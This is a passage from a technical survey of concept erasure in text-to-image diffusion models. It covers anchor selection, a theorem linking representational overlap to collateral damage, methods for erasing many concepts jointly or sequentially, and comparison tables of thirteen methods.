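SEC stands for "sibling exclusive concepts", and the condition $\mathrm{Excl}(a,c)=1$ means that nothing can have the defining attributes of both $a$ and $c$. A beagle is a sibling of a corgi because both are dogs and no dog is both breeds. But a beagle is not a sibling of "dog", because it is a kind of dog.

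A language model proposes the siblings, and two scores then rank them. The first measures how strongly a candidate $a$ evokes the same things as the target:

$$U(a,c)=\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{w}P(w\mid a)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{w}P(w\mid c)}$$

The sums run over $K$ words associated with the target, and $P(w\mid a)$ is the probability that BERT, a language model, fills a gap with the word $w$ in sentences such as "A key visual cue of $a$ is …". Zhang and colleagues added this score because related words in a prompt can bring back an erased concept. After they erased "blood", prompts with words such as "wound" and "stain" still produced red stains. An anchor associated with the same words is more likely to let the target return, so SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

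The second score checks whether the candidate fits into sentences written for the target:

$$\mathrm{CoS}(a,c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(p_{c\to a})}$$

$P$ is a set of prompts, $p_{c\to a}$ is a prompt with the target replaced by the candidate, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If "a dog on a leash" has a perplexity of 30, "a cat on a leash" 40 and "a turtle on a leash" 60, the cat scores 0.75 and the turtle 0.5. The best candidate becomes the anchor, and the next best join the list of concepts to preserve.

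Zhang and colleagues added SELECT to SPEED, the null-space method, and erased nine objects. With general anchors such as "sky" and "ground", a classifier still recognised the target in 35.6% of images on average. With SELECT, it did so in 0.5%, and recognition of synonyms and variants fell from 44.1% to 7.6%. Accuracy on neighbours only rose from 91.6% to 92.5%, so the gain was almost entirely in erasure. However, "sky" is a weak baseline for replacing a dog, because close relatives worked much better in the AGE experiments.

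Results for celebrities were more mixed. With MACE, SELECT lowered recognition of the erased people from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the others also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%. For this test, Zhang and colleagues left siblings off the preserve list, because a sibling of one target can be a target itself.

#### Why some targets depend more on the anchor

The SELECT paper also looks at how an erasure is distributed within the model. Zhang and colleagues took one cross-attention layer at a time from a model edited with SPEED, put it into the original model and measured how much the target weakened. If $p(u)$ is layer $u$'s share of the total effect over 16 layers, the dispersion of the concept is

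$$D=\frac{1}{16}\exp\Big(-\sum_u p(u)\log p(u)\Big)$$

If a single layer accounts for the whole effect, $D$ is 1/16, and if all layers contribute equally, it is 1. Across about 100 concepts of each kind, the effects were concentrated for celebrities and more spread out for objects and artistic styles. Within each kind, concepts with more spread-out effects tended to be harder to erase. The effect of "dog", which covers many different-looking animals, was more spread out than that of "corgi".

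This is a correlation, measured with an editing method that changes only cross-attention, but it suggests that a broad word is harder to erase than a narrow one partly because it stands for more things.

### Why overlap should cause damage

Erasing a concept mostly damages the concepts close to it. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept affects a local region of the space of concepts, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same when they compared a target's neighbours with random concepts. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a target and its neighbours share part of the model's internal representation, so no method can remove the target without disturbing its neighbours. They give a measure of this entanglement and a theorem about the damage it makes unavoidable.

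#### The overlap coefficient

Let $\Phi_\theta(p)$ be the output of one cross-attention layer for the prompt $p$, averaged over the positions in the image. Wang and colleagues normally use the layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through 50 denoising steps. The region $R_c$ of a concept consists of the activations $\Phi_\theta(p)$ from all prompts whose images show that concept. $R_c^{(\rho)}$ is the same region enlarged to include every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. For a target $u$, the overlap coefficient is

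$$\kappa(u)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\mathrm{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)}\Big)}$$

It is the share of the target's region that also belongs to some other concept, from 0 (none of the region) to 1 (all of it).

Nobody can compute such volumes in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They collect activations from 50 prompts each for the target and ten similar concepts, and count as neighbours those whose average activation is close to the target's. Their estimate is the share of target samples that lie within $\rho$ of a sample from any neighbour, where $\rho$ is the median distance between two target samples. For horse, the estimate is 0.81. Counting one neighbour at a time, 78% of the horse samples lie within $\rho$ of a mare sample, 72% of a pony sample, 41% of a donkey sample and 30% of a zebra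 sample.

#### The bound and its proof

The theorem concerns two quantities. An erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt at all produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The damage $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the erasure moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, with every other concept counting equally. The theorem states that

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

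so damage must grow in proportion to the overlap. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon=0$) and perfect preservation ($\gamma=0$) are incompatible.

$L$ comes from the first assumption, that the probability of a concept can't change much unless the activation changes. If $g_\theta(p)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ draws the target for the prompt $p$, then for any two prompts, and for the original model and the erased one,

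$$|g_{\theta'}(p)-g_{\theta''}(p')|\le L\,\lVert\Phi_{\theta'}(p)-\Phi_{\theta''}(p')\rVert_2$$

The second assumption is that the erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

The proof has three steps. First, for a prompt whose activation lies in the horse region, the model draws a horse with probability 1 before the erasure and at most $\varepsilon$ after it. The probability falls by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Second, some prompts for other concepts have activations where their regions overlap the horse region, and these activations must also move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Third, if at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, the average movement across all prompts for other concepts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

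Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at 0.174 by varying prompts and comparing how much the activations and the images changed. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the forced movement is $0.95/0.174\approx5.5$. The bound on average damage is then 4.4 for horse, 4.9 for dog ($\kappa=0.89$) and 1.5 for castle ($\kappa=0.27$).

#### From the target's region to other concepts' prompts

The third step depends on an assumption called mass-volume regularity, which appears only in Appendix G. $\kappa$ is defined as a share of the horse region, but the proof needs a share of the prompts for everything else. The assumption is that this share of prompts is at least as large as $\kappa$. According to the appendix, this holds when each concept's activations are spread roughly evenly over its region.

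An even spread isn't enough. If all regions have the same volume, the share of donkey prompts in the horse region equals the share of the horse region that donkey covers, which is 0.41. The average of these shares over all other concepts is at most $\kappa$, because $\kappa$ measures what the concepts cover together, and it is usually much smaller. The estimates average 0.50 over horse's seven neighbours, but only about 0.05 over all 64 other concepts in the paper's classifier vocabulary, most of which hardly overlap with horse. The bound for horse then falls from 4.4 to 0.3.

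The second step also has a gap. The first assumption by itself forces a prompt to move by only

$$\lVert\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)-\Phi_\theta(p)\rVert_2\ \ge\ \frac{g_\theta(p)-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $\hat\theta$ denotes the weights after erasure. If a prompt for a mare draws what a detector counts as a horse, $g_\theta(p)$ is close to 1 and the activation has to move. If a prompt for a donkey draws a horse only 2% of the time, the right-hand side is negative for $\varepsilon=0.05$, and nothing forces the activation to move. The proof covers the donkey by extending the minimum movement from the horse region to everything within $\rho$ of it "by continuity". But continuity only guarantees similar movement at very short distances, and $\rho$ is as large as the typical distance between two horse samples.

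The theorem follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. The first assumption alone implies only that erasure must change the results of prompts that already produced the target, which most people would not call collateral damage. The stronger claim, that erasing "horse" must also damage "donkey" because the two concepts are similar, can only be supported by the experiments.

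Some evidence also counts against the claim that the bound covers any method of erasure. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ only for prompt changes in the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the erased one. They left SEOT out of one set of measurements because its effect on the chosen layer was too small to measure, yet SEOT stopped the model from generating castles for 98% of direct prompts. The images changed a lot while the activations at that layer hardly moved, which the first assumption rules out unless $L$ is very large. A filter on finished images would be an even clearer exception, since it moves no activations.

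### What the experiments show

STEREO is the best method for testing the role of $\kappa$ because it erased 93% to 100% of every target on direct prompts, so differences in damage can't come from differences in erasure. The table combines the five main targets with five that Wang and colleagues added to fill the gap between castle and the animals. A preservation score of 100% means that a classifier recognises neighbours as often as it did before erasure.

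| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbours preserved by STEREO | Some of the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | Fortress, palace, cathedral |
| Snake | 0.37 | 25.1% | Cobra, python |
| Fish | 0.52 | 23.2% | Cod, salmon |
| Tree | 0.63 | 26.6% | Oak, pine |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 19.2% | Monarch butterfly, moth |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | Kitten, tiger |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | Mare, donkey |
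| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | Grizzly, panda |
| Car | 0.83 | 16.0% | Sedan, van |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | Puppy, labrador |

The five main targets follow the order of $\kappa$ exactly. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation is −0.81, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order. This is good evidence of a trend, though the classifier used a somewhat different list of labels for the added targets.

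The trend is weaker for other methods. Averaged over STEREO and three others, preservation for the added targets fell steadily with $\kappa$, but only from 65.0% for snake to 58.8% for car. ESD preserved 93.5% of dog's neighbours and 83.0% of castle's, the reverse of the prediction, but it also erased dog less completely, which makes this comparison less reliable. None of the thirteen methods in the paper's full comparison combined strong erasure with strong preservation on average.

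A low $\kappa$ seems to make a clean erasure possible. In the results for individual targets, only castle and snake had a method that erased more than 90% on direct prompts and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. For castle, SEOT scored 98% on both. STEREO still damaged castle's neighbours badly, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the damage.

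#### Are the neighbours really neighbours?

Horse's neighbours include mares, which are themselves horses, and dog has the same problem. Its five neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. Fox, coyote and jackal were candidates, but none was close enough to dog to be included. Saha and colleagues would count the loss of 98% of the labradors and puppies as a rare success, but Wang and colleagues count it as the worst damage in their study.

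Castle's neighbours, by contrast, are mostly different kinds of building. The headline comparison between dog and castle therefore mixes two effects: how far the representations overlap and how many of the neighbours belong to the target category. Oddly, ESD's result for snake counts as a clean erasure because "snake" stopped producing anything the classifier labelled a snake, even though the model still drew 81% of the cobras, pythons and other snakes.

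This doesn't explain the whole trend, because snake, fish and tree also have only members of their own category as neighbours but have a lower $\kappa$ than dog. The paper's example images also show harm to a true neighbour, as STEREO ruined donkey when it erased horse. But $\kappa$ would be a better guide to unwanted damage if it left out the target's own subclasses. For horse, this version of $\kappa$ would be between 0.41, the share that donkey alone covers, and 0.81.

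#### Movement inside the model

The theorem concerns activations, so Wang and colleagues also measured those. They erased "horse" with six methods, and each method moved the activations for neighbouring concepts further than those for unrelated ones. With TRUST, a fine-tuning method, activations moved by an average of 15.8 for horse prompts, 8.8 for neighbours, and 3.1 for castles and cars. STEREO moved the activations for neighbours further than those for horses.

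They then compared targets, using a later layer of the U-Net and a different way of averaging, which gives larger numbers. STEREO moved the neighbours of castle by 76, cat by 234, horse by 233, bear by 241 and dog by 257. All five methods moved castle's neighbours less than those of any other target. Neighbours can move far without much visible damage. ESD moved dog's neighbours by 235, more than it moved those of any other target, and still preserved 93.5% of them.

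Wang and colleagues also solved the bound for $L$ at each of STEREO's results. If STEREO caused exactly the minimum damage, every target should give the same value, and the values agree closely, at 0.0032 to 0.0035. However, this calculation takes $\kappa$ from the middle layer and the movement from the later one, while the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. The paper also reports $\kappa$ at the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat and 0.91 for bear. With those values, the estimates of $L$ differ by more than a factor of three, from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

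The estimate of $\kappa$ also varies with the denoising step. For castle, it is 0.77 at step 10, about the same as for the animals, and 0.27 at step 25. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of the targets, which is fairly stable, instead of the absolute values.

#### SDXL and FLUX

On SDXL, ESD preserved 90.9% of cat's neighbours, 85.0% of castle's and 77.1% of dog's. This is the order that $\kappa$ predicts, with values of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.92 respectively. Stronger erasure can't explain the order, because dog's neighbours were damaged most even though ESD erased dog least. But three targets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Castle's $\kappa$ was also only 0.27 on another model, compared with 0.72 on SDXL, so a developer can't reuse one model's estimate for another.

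For FLUX, a substitute measure based on joint attention gave values near 1 for every pair of concepts, even airplane and teapot, so the role of $\kappa$ remains untested on that model. ESD on FLUX preserved only 36% to 41% of the neighbours of dog, cat and castle, but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. FLUX's T5 text encoder showed no overlap for any of the five main targets, which suggests that entanglement can arise in the denoiser even when text representations are well separated.

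#### Styles, identities and harmful content

Wang and colleagues tested only objects because, they say, detectors for objects are the most mature. They list styles, identities and harmful content as untested, though they expect a style such as Monet's to have a high $\kappa$ because it sits among other Impressionist styles. The SELECT paper reports results for celebrities, but these show how an erasure spreads across layers, not how far two faces overlap within one layer. Identities should still be testable, since Zhang and colleagues used existing celebrity-recognition software to check 200 faces.

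## What changes when many concepts must be erased?

Erasing one concept already damages the concepts close to it, and with more targets the damage can add up. How it adds up depends on whether the targets are erased jointly or sequentially. A developer who has a list of 100 celebrities before releasing a model can erase them jointly, in one operation that takes the whole list into account. The main risk is interference, where erasing one celebrity weakens the erasure of another, or where many small changes together ruin a face that no single change would have ruined. A company that receives opt-out requests after release may have to erase concepts sequentially. Each edit then starts from weights that earlier edits have changed, so it can bring back an earlier target or add to the damage to other concepts.

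Users can also name several erased concepts in one prompt, such as Mario and a polar bear. A method that removes each concept when it is prompted alone may still fail when they are prompted together. This compositional task differs from erasing a combination such as "boys" with "beer", because each concept is unwanted by itself, not only in combination.

### How MACE erases a list of 100

MACE was the first widely used method for erasing long lists of concepts. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier methods usually handled fewer than five concepts at once. Training on one concept after another made a model forget what it had learned, and training on all the concepts together made them interfere with each other. MACE avoids both problems by training a separate LoRA adapter for each concept and then combining the adapters.

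The first closed-form edit removes traces of the targets from the surrounding words. It gives each of those words the key and value it would have if a general term replaced the target in the prompt. It does not edit the target's own words, since other concepts may share them.

To train each adapter, MACE uses a segmentation program to find where the target appears in generated images. Over 50 training steps, the adapter learns to reduce the attention from this area to the target's name. Most of these steps use images with little noise. Early in generation, when images are still noisy, a picture of the actor Paul Walker is only a vague outline that could become anyone, so changing the model's predictions at that stage could also affect pictures of Paul Wesley.

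The last step merges the adapters. Let $W_0$ be an original key or value matrix, $W'$ the same matrix after the first edit, and $\Delta W_i$ the adapter for target $i$. MACE solves

$$\min_W\;\sum_{i}\sum_{e\in E_i}\lVert We-(W'+\Delta W_i)e\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{p}\lVert Wp-W_0p\rVert_2^2$$

where $E_i$ contains embeddings from prompts about target $i$ and the embeddings $p$ come from text that the edit should not affect. This is the UCE problem with a different goal. Each target should produce the output that its own adapter would give, instead of the output of an anchor.

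Lu and colleagues tested the parts of MACE by erasing 100 celebrities and checking 100 others with a celebrity detector.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First edit only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters combined by a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Adapters merged with the equation | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Merged, with training focused on low noise | 4.3% | 84.6% |

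The weighted sum erased almost everyone on the list but also two thirds of the people who should have stayed. Because the weights add up to one, changes specific to one adapter shrink to about a hundredth of their strength, while changes common to all the adapters keep their full strength. These common changes probably affect celebrities in general. The merging equation roughly doubled recognition of the other celebrities but made erasure somewhat less effective. Focusing training on low noise then improved both results, so much of MACE's success comes from how it trains the adapters as well as how it merges them.

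Closed-form editing alone, as in UCE, did worse on long lists of targets. Once UCE had more than ten targets, it quickly damaged the 100 celebrities it was supposed to preserve. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists, the FID on everyday captions was 77.7 for UCE, 12.7 for MACE and 14.0 for the original model. MACE's overall score also fell noticeably as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could prevent it from erasing thousands.

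### Longer lists and shared modules

A separate adapter for every target repeats work if the targets are similar. In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong and colleagues instead train one adapter for up to 50 people or artistic styles. It changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W(z)=g(z)\,B\,C(z)\,A$$

Here $z$ describes the prompt, $g(z)$ is the gate that stays nearly closed for prompts unlike the targets, and $A$ and $B$ are ordinary LoRA matrices. The small matrix $C(z)$ is new. In an ordinary LoRA, each feature that $A$ detects always triggers the same direction in $B$. $C(z)$ can change these pairings for each prompt, depending on which clusters of target prompts that prompt resembles. The method keeps $C(z)$ close to the identity matrix, which would leave the pairings unchanged.

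As the list of targets grows, the method adds clusters but increases the rank much more slowly. Giving each target four directions of its own would require a rank of 200 for 50 targets. Gong and colleagues report that their adapter needs much less storage than MACE's adapters and can erase 50 people while preserving others. In one example, they erased Donald Trump, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama but kept Jimmy Carter, John F. Kennedy and Nelson Mandela.

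The changing pairings also help erase a single broad target. When the target was violence, a classifier flagged 15.3% of images generated with an ordinary LoRA and 5.5% with the full method. However, sharing one adapter makes it hard to remove a single target later, because no part of $A$ or $B$ is specific to one person.

*Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tests its method, ETC, on more than 2,000 concepts and describes earlier methods as limited to a few hundred. ETC represents each concept as a distribution of embeddings instead of a single point. It then calculates how to move the target distributions while holding their boundaries in place, so nobody has to choose anchor concepts. A module called MoEraser learns to make these moves. It is a mixture of experts, a network whose specialised parts handle different inputs.

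ETC also makes its module, MoEraser, harder to remove. Seo and colleagues add noise to the layer that passes on the text embeddings and train MoEraser to compensate, so deleting the module leaves the model with noisy embeddings. But if the model is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, anyone can still download the original layer.

Closed-form methods have also improved. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng et al., 2026) reports that its method, ScaPre, can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method before image quality becomes unacceptable. Besides the number of targets, how they relate to each other also matters. *HOSE* (2026) predicts that edits for unrelated concepts will be fairly independent but edits for related ones will interact, although it mainly tests single concepts.

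### Three objects at once in FLUX

Erasing long lists of concepts changes so much at once that it is hard to see how damage grows. The Differential Vector Erasure paper, by Zhang and colleagues, makes a smaller comparison by erasing 12 kinds of object from FLUX, first one at a time and then in 12 groups of three. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased objects and the remaining ones.

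| Method | Erased, one target | Erased, three targets | Retained, one target | Retained, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 4.2% | 2.1% | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| ESD | 26.3% | 23.9% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| EraseAnything | 28.8% | 23.1% | 82.8% | 55.6% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 3.3% | 3.5% | 86.3% | 71.7% |

Going from one target to three hardly affected erasure, but recognition of the retained objects fell by 15 to 27 percentage points. A test that counted only erased objects would have missed nearly all of the damage. The smallest drop was still 14.6 points, with Differential Vector Erasure, even though this method leaves the weights unchanged and instead corrects the predicted velocity during generation.

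Results varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. After the parachute, banana and Siamese cat were erased together, recognition of the other nine objects was 78% with Differential Vector Erasure, 47% with ESD and 24% with Concept Ablation. When the cassette player, chain saw and French horn were erased, Differential Vector Erasure preserved the least, at 61%, compared with 84% for ESD and 77% for Concept Ablation. ESD preserved more than Differential Vector Erasure in four of the 12 groups. Small differences are unreliable with only 20 images per object, but these are large enough to suggest that the best method depends on which targets are erased together.

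Differential Vector Erasure calculates each target's correction from the user's original velocity and adds the corrections together, so the order of the targets doesn't matter. The corrections can still interfere with each other. If two targets are similar, such as two breeds of dog, their corrections point in nearly the same direction, and the sum can push the picture about twice as far as necessary.

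### When requests arrive one after another

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) considers erasure requests that arrive over time, such as a parent who wants violent content removed and an artist who later asks for the removal of copyrighted work. It sets three requirements: each new target must disappear, earlier targets must stay erased, and the model must keep its unrelated abilities. It found that existing methods soon ruined the model's general abilities. The most damaged concepts were those with text embeddings close to an erased concept's, as is also the case after a single erasure.

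#### Why damage accumulates

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* explains the accumulation for closed-form edits. An edit for one target with a single token adds a matrix of the form $\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$. For any embedding $c$, the number $\beta_i^{\top}c$ sets how strongly the edit acts, and the vector $\alpha_i$ sets the direction in which it moves the output. After a series of edits, the squared size of the total movement is

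$$\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}c\Big\rVert_2^2=\sum_i(\beta_i^{\top}c)^2\lVert\alpha_i\rVert_2^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(\beta_i^{\top}c)(\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j)(\beta_j^{\top}c)$$

Suppose each of 100 edits moves the output for "castle" by 0.1, too little to notice. The total movement is 1 if the individual movements are all at right angles to one another, and 10 if they all point the same way. Edits that share an anchor, the concept that replaces the erased one, make this worse. When "a person" replaces every celebrity, each edit can also shift the output for "a person", and the shifts build up in every prompt that mentions people.

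The paper's method, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED, the closed-form method that protects a list of concepts. The first keeps the shared anchor fixed. The second applies when earlier edits already affect the new target, and it removes from the new edit the main directions in which those edits moved the output. CEASE can find these directions from the sum of all past changes, without storing each one.

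The next table shows the results of erasing 100 celebrities one by one from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID compares the edited model's images for everyday captions with the original model's, so an unchanged model would score 0.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7 |
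| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

The UCE and RECE models no longer drew any recognisable celebrities, so their zeros don't show successful erasure. Prompts for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of an ordinary portrait. CEASE preserved the other celebrities best, but on everyday captions it was only slightly better than Concept Ablation, a much older method that erased every celebrity, including those it should have kept.

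In this test, collapse was a bigger problem than the return of erased targets. Erased targets can still return, because a later edit can move an earlier target's output away from its anchor unless a constraint prevents it. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) checks for this by generating images in each erased style after every later request. None of the styles reappeared, but the evidence is a set of example images.

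#### DUGE

Trained methods need other ways to limit the damage. *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) calls the gradual loss of other abilities "generalization erosion" and introduces DUGE, a method that trains the cross-attention layers with three loss terms.

The erasure term applies the idea of reversed guidance to attention maps. A frozen model supplies the map $A_c$ for the target's prompt and the map $A_u$ for an empty prompt. The new model's map for the target should then match

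$$A_n=A_u-(A_c-A_u)$$

If the attention at one position is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for "horse", the goal is 0.1. If the attention for "horse" is 0.5 instead, the goal is −0.1. Attention weights can't be negative, so training can only push the weight towards zero.

The other two terms protect the rest of the model. One trains it on a small set of captions that don't mention any target, paired with images generated by the original model. The other penalises changes to the weights since the previous step. By itself, this penalty can't prevent slow drift over many requests, because it compares each step only with the one before. The captions and images do more to keep the model near its starting point.

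Thakral and colleagues tested DUGE on sequences of three and five objects from a set of 20, and checked general quality on about 4,800 everyday captions that didn't name the targets. Participants in a user study gave the erasures an average score above 95%. The longest sequence had five steps, compared with 100 in the CEASE test, so these results are weak evidence of how DUGE would perform after years of requests.

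### Several targets in one picture

Most tests of multiple targets still show each one in a separate image. This made some sense for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which struggles to draw several characters in one scene, but FLUX can do it. *MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of about 28,000 prompts that combine two or three targets from a set of ten characters and ten objects. It includes a prompt only if FLUX drew all of the prompt's targets in all three images generated from it.

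Their method, Mosaic, trains one LoRA adapter per target and decides at each position in the picture which adapter to use. It relies on the observation that an adapter changes the predicted velocity mostly where its target appears. At each step, the program computes the original velocity $v$ and the velocity $v_i$ from each adapter. The distance between them forms a map $D_i$, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1, giving $M_i$. Adapter $i$ acts wherever

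$$\frac{D_i}{\sum_jD_j}\,M_i\ge0.07$$

and the original model supplies the velocity wherever no adapter acts. Suppose the maps already run from 0 to 1. On Mario's hat, the value is 0.9 for the Mario adapter and 0.1 for the polar bear adapter, which gives 0.81 and 0.01, so only the Mario adapter acts. In the background, where both values are 0.1, each result is 0.05 and the original model takes over. Where two targets touch, both adapters can pass the threshold, and the blending formula as printed would then add their full velocities together.

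Ko and colleagues report an erasure success rate for which higher is better, whereas lower is better for the measure of the same name in the surveys. When two characters had to be erased from one picture, Mosaic scored 55.2%, an adapted version of MACE 29.2% and EraseAnything 4.0%. For a character and an object, the scores were 34.2%, 20.9% and 2.9%. EraseAnything preserved the rest of the scene slightly better than Mosaic, but it had changed very little of the picture. Mosaic is a clear improvement, but it still fails on about half of the character pairs and two thirds of the mixed pairs. It also needs about 2.5 times as much computation per image as FLUX alone, even though it stops blending after 21 of the 28 steps.

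### Choosing a strategy for a growing list

| Strategy | To add a target | To withdraw a target | What grows with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a loss | Train again | Go back to an older copy and repeat the other erasures | Training time, damage |
| Closed-form editing | Solve again | Solve again without it | Damage |
| Merged adapters (MACE) | Train an adapter and merge again | Merge again without it | Training time |
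| Separate modules | Train a module | Delete the module | Storage, time per image |
| One shared module | Retrain the module | Retrain the module | Clusters and, more slowly, rank |
| Generation-time intervention | Add a description | Delete the description | Time per image |

Closed-form editing makes some sequential erasure unnecessary. Li and colleagues report that SPEED erases 100 concepts in about five seconds. A provider that has kept the original weights can therefore recompute the edit for the whole list whenever a request arrives or an artist grants a licence. This avoids editing weights that have already been edited, though erasing a long list of concepts together can still damage the model. Trained methods benefit more from sequential erasure because repeating every earlier run could take days.

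Separate modules are the easiest to withdraw, but each one makes the model larger. One SPM adds as little as 0.05% to the size of a model, so at that rate 100 would add 5%, and 2,000 would double it. Generation-time methods can become impractical with far fewer targets. Differential Vector Erasure makes extra predictions for each target, which raised the time per image from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds with one target. At that rate, three targets would take about 38 seconds and 100 targets about 18 minutes. Calculating the directions in advance brings the time for one target back to 5.5 seconds, but it erases less and lowers image quality. Mosaic has a similar problem because it runs the model once for every adapter, and it would need a way to pick the few adapters relevant to a prompt.

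Edits to the key and value matrices are limited by the dimension of the embedding space, which is 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Setting the outputs for 768 targets with linearly independent embeddings would determine the entire matrix and leave no freedom to protect other concepts. With 2,000 targets, a single matrix generally couldn't give every target its intended output. Damage can begin long before this limit, since UCE already has trouble with more than ten celebrities. A module such as MoEraser can treat different regions of the embedding space differently, which one fixed matrix can't do.

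## Does a method's class predict how much it erases and how much it damages?

The survey behind the three-axis scheme treats a method's class as a guide to its performance. Two of its tables rate every pairing of intervention level and optimisation strategy for effectiveness (how well such methods remove a concept) and utility (how well they preserve everything else). One table groups the twelve pairings by level and the other by strategy. The ratings should therefore be the same in both tables, but they differ for six pairings.

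| Level | Strategy | Effectiveness, table by level | Effectiveness, table by strategy | Utility, table by level | Utility, table by strategy | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Loss-based | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High | No |
| Text encoder | Closed-form | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High | No |
| Text encoder | Add-on module | Low–moderate | Low–moderate | High | High | Yes |
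| Text encoder | Adversarial | High | Moderate | Low–moderate | Moderate | No |
| Cross-attention | Loss-based | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| Cross-attention | Closed-form | Moderate–high | Moderate–high | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| Cross-attention | Add-on module | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate–high | High | No |
| Cross-attention | Adversarial | High | High | Low–moderate | Low–moderate | Yes |
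| U-Net | Loss-based | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low–moderate | No |
| U-Net | Closed-form | Moderate–high | Moderate–high | Low–moderate | Low–moderate | Yes |
| U-Net | Add-on module | Moderate–high | Moderate | Moderate–high | Moderate–high | No |
| U-Net | Adversarial | High | High | Low | Low | Yes |

The survey's tables by strategy and by level, neither of which is based on measurements, differ on its main claim about depth. In the table by strategy, loss-based methods become more effective from the text encoder to the U-Net, and their utility falls from high to low–moderate. In the table by level, they get "moderate" for everything at all three levels, so depth makes no difference to their ratings.

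The two tables agree on some testable predictions. At every level, adversarial training is at least as effective as any other strategy and has the lowest utility. Add-on modules preserve the rest of the model at least as well as any other strategy.

### Thirteen methods on the same targets

Wang and colleagues made the widest comparison, using thirteen methods to erase dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each method and target, they usually generated 100 images from direct prompts, 100 to 235 from indirect prompts, 500 of similar concepts and 150 of unrelated ones, such as a cactus or a melon. They used the same prompts and random seeds for every method. They then used CLIP to pick the best label for each image from a list of 65. The table shows averages over the five targets.

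| Method | Family | Erased on direct prompts | Leaked on indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| RECE | Closed-form | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 12.8% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
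| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4% | 17.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6% | – | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2% | – | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning, adversarial | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning, adversarial | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| SEOT | Generation-time | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| SAeUron | Generation-time | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
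| SLD | Generation-time | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SAFREE | Generation-time | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |

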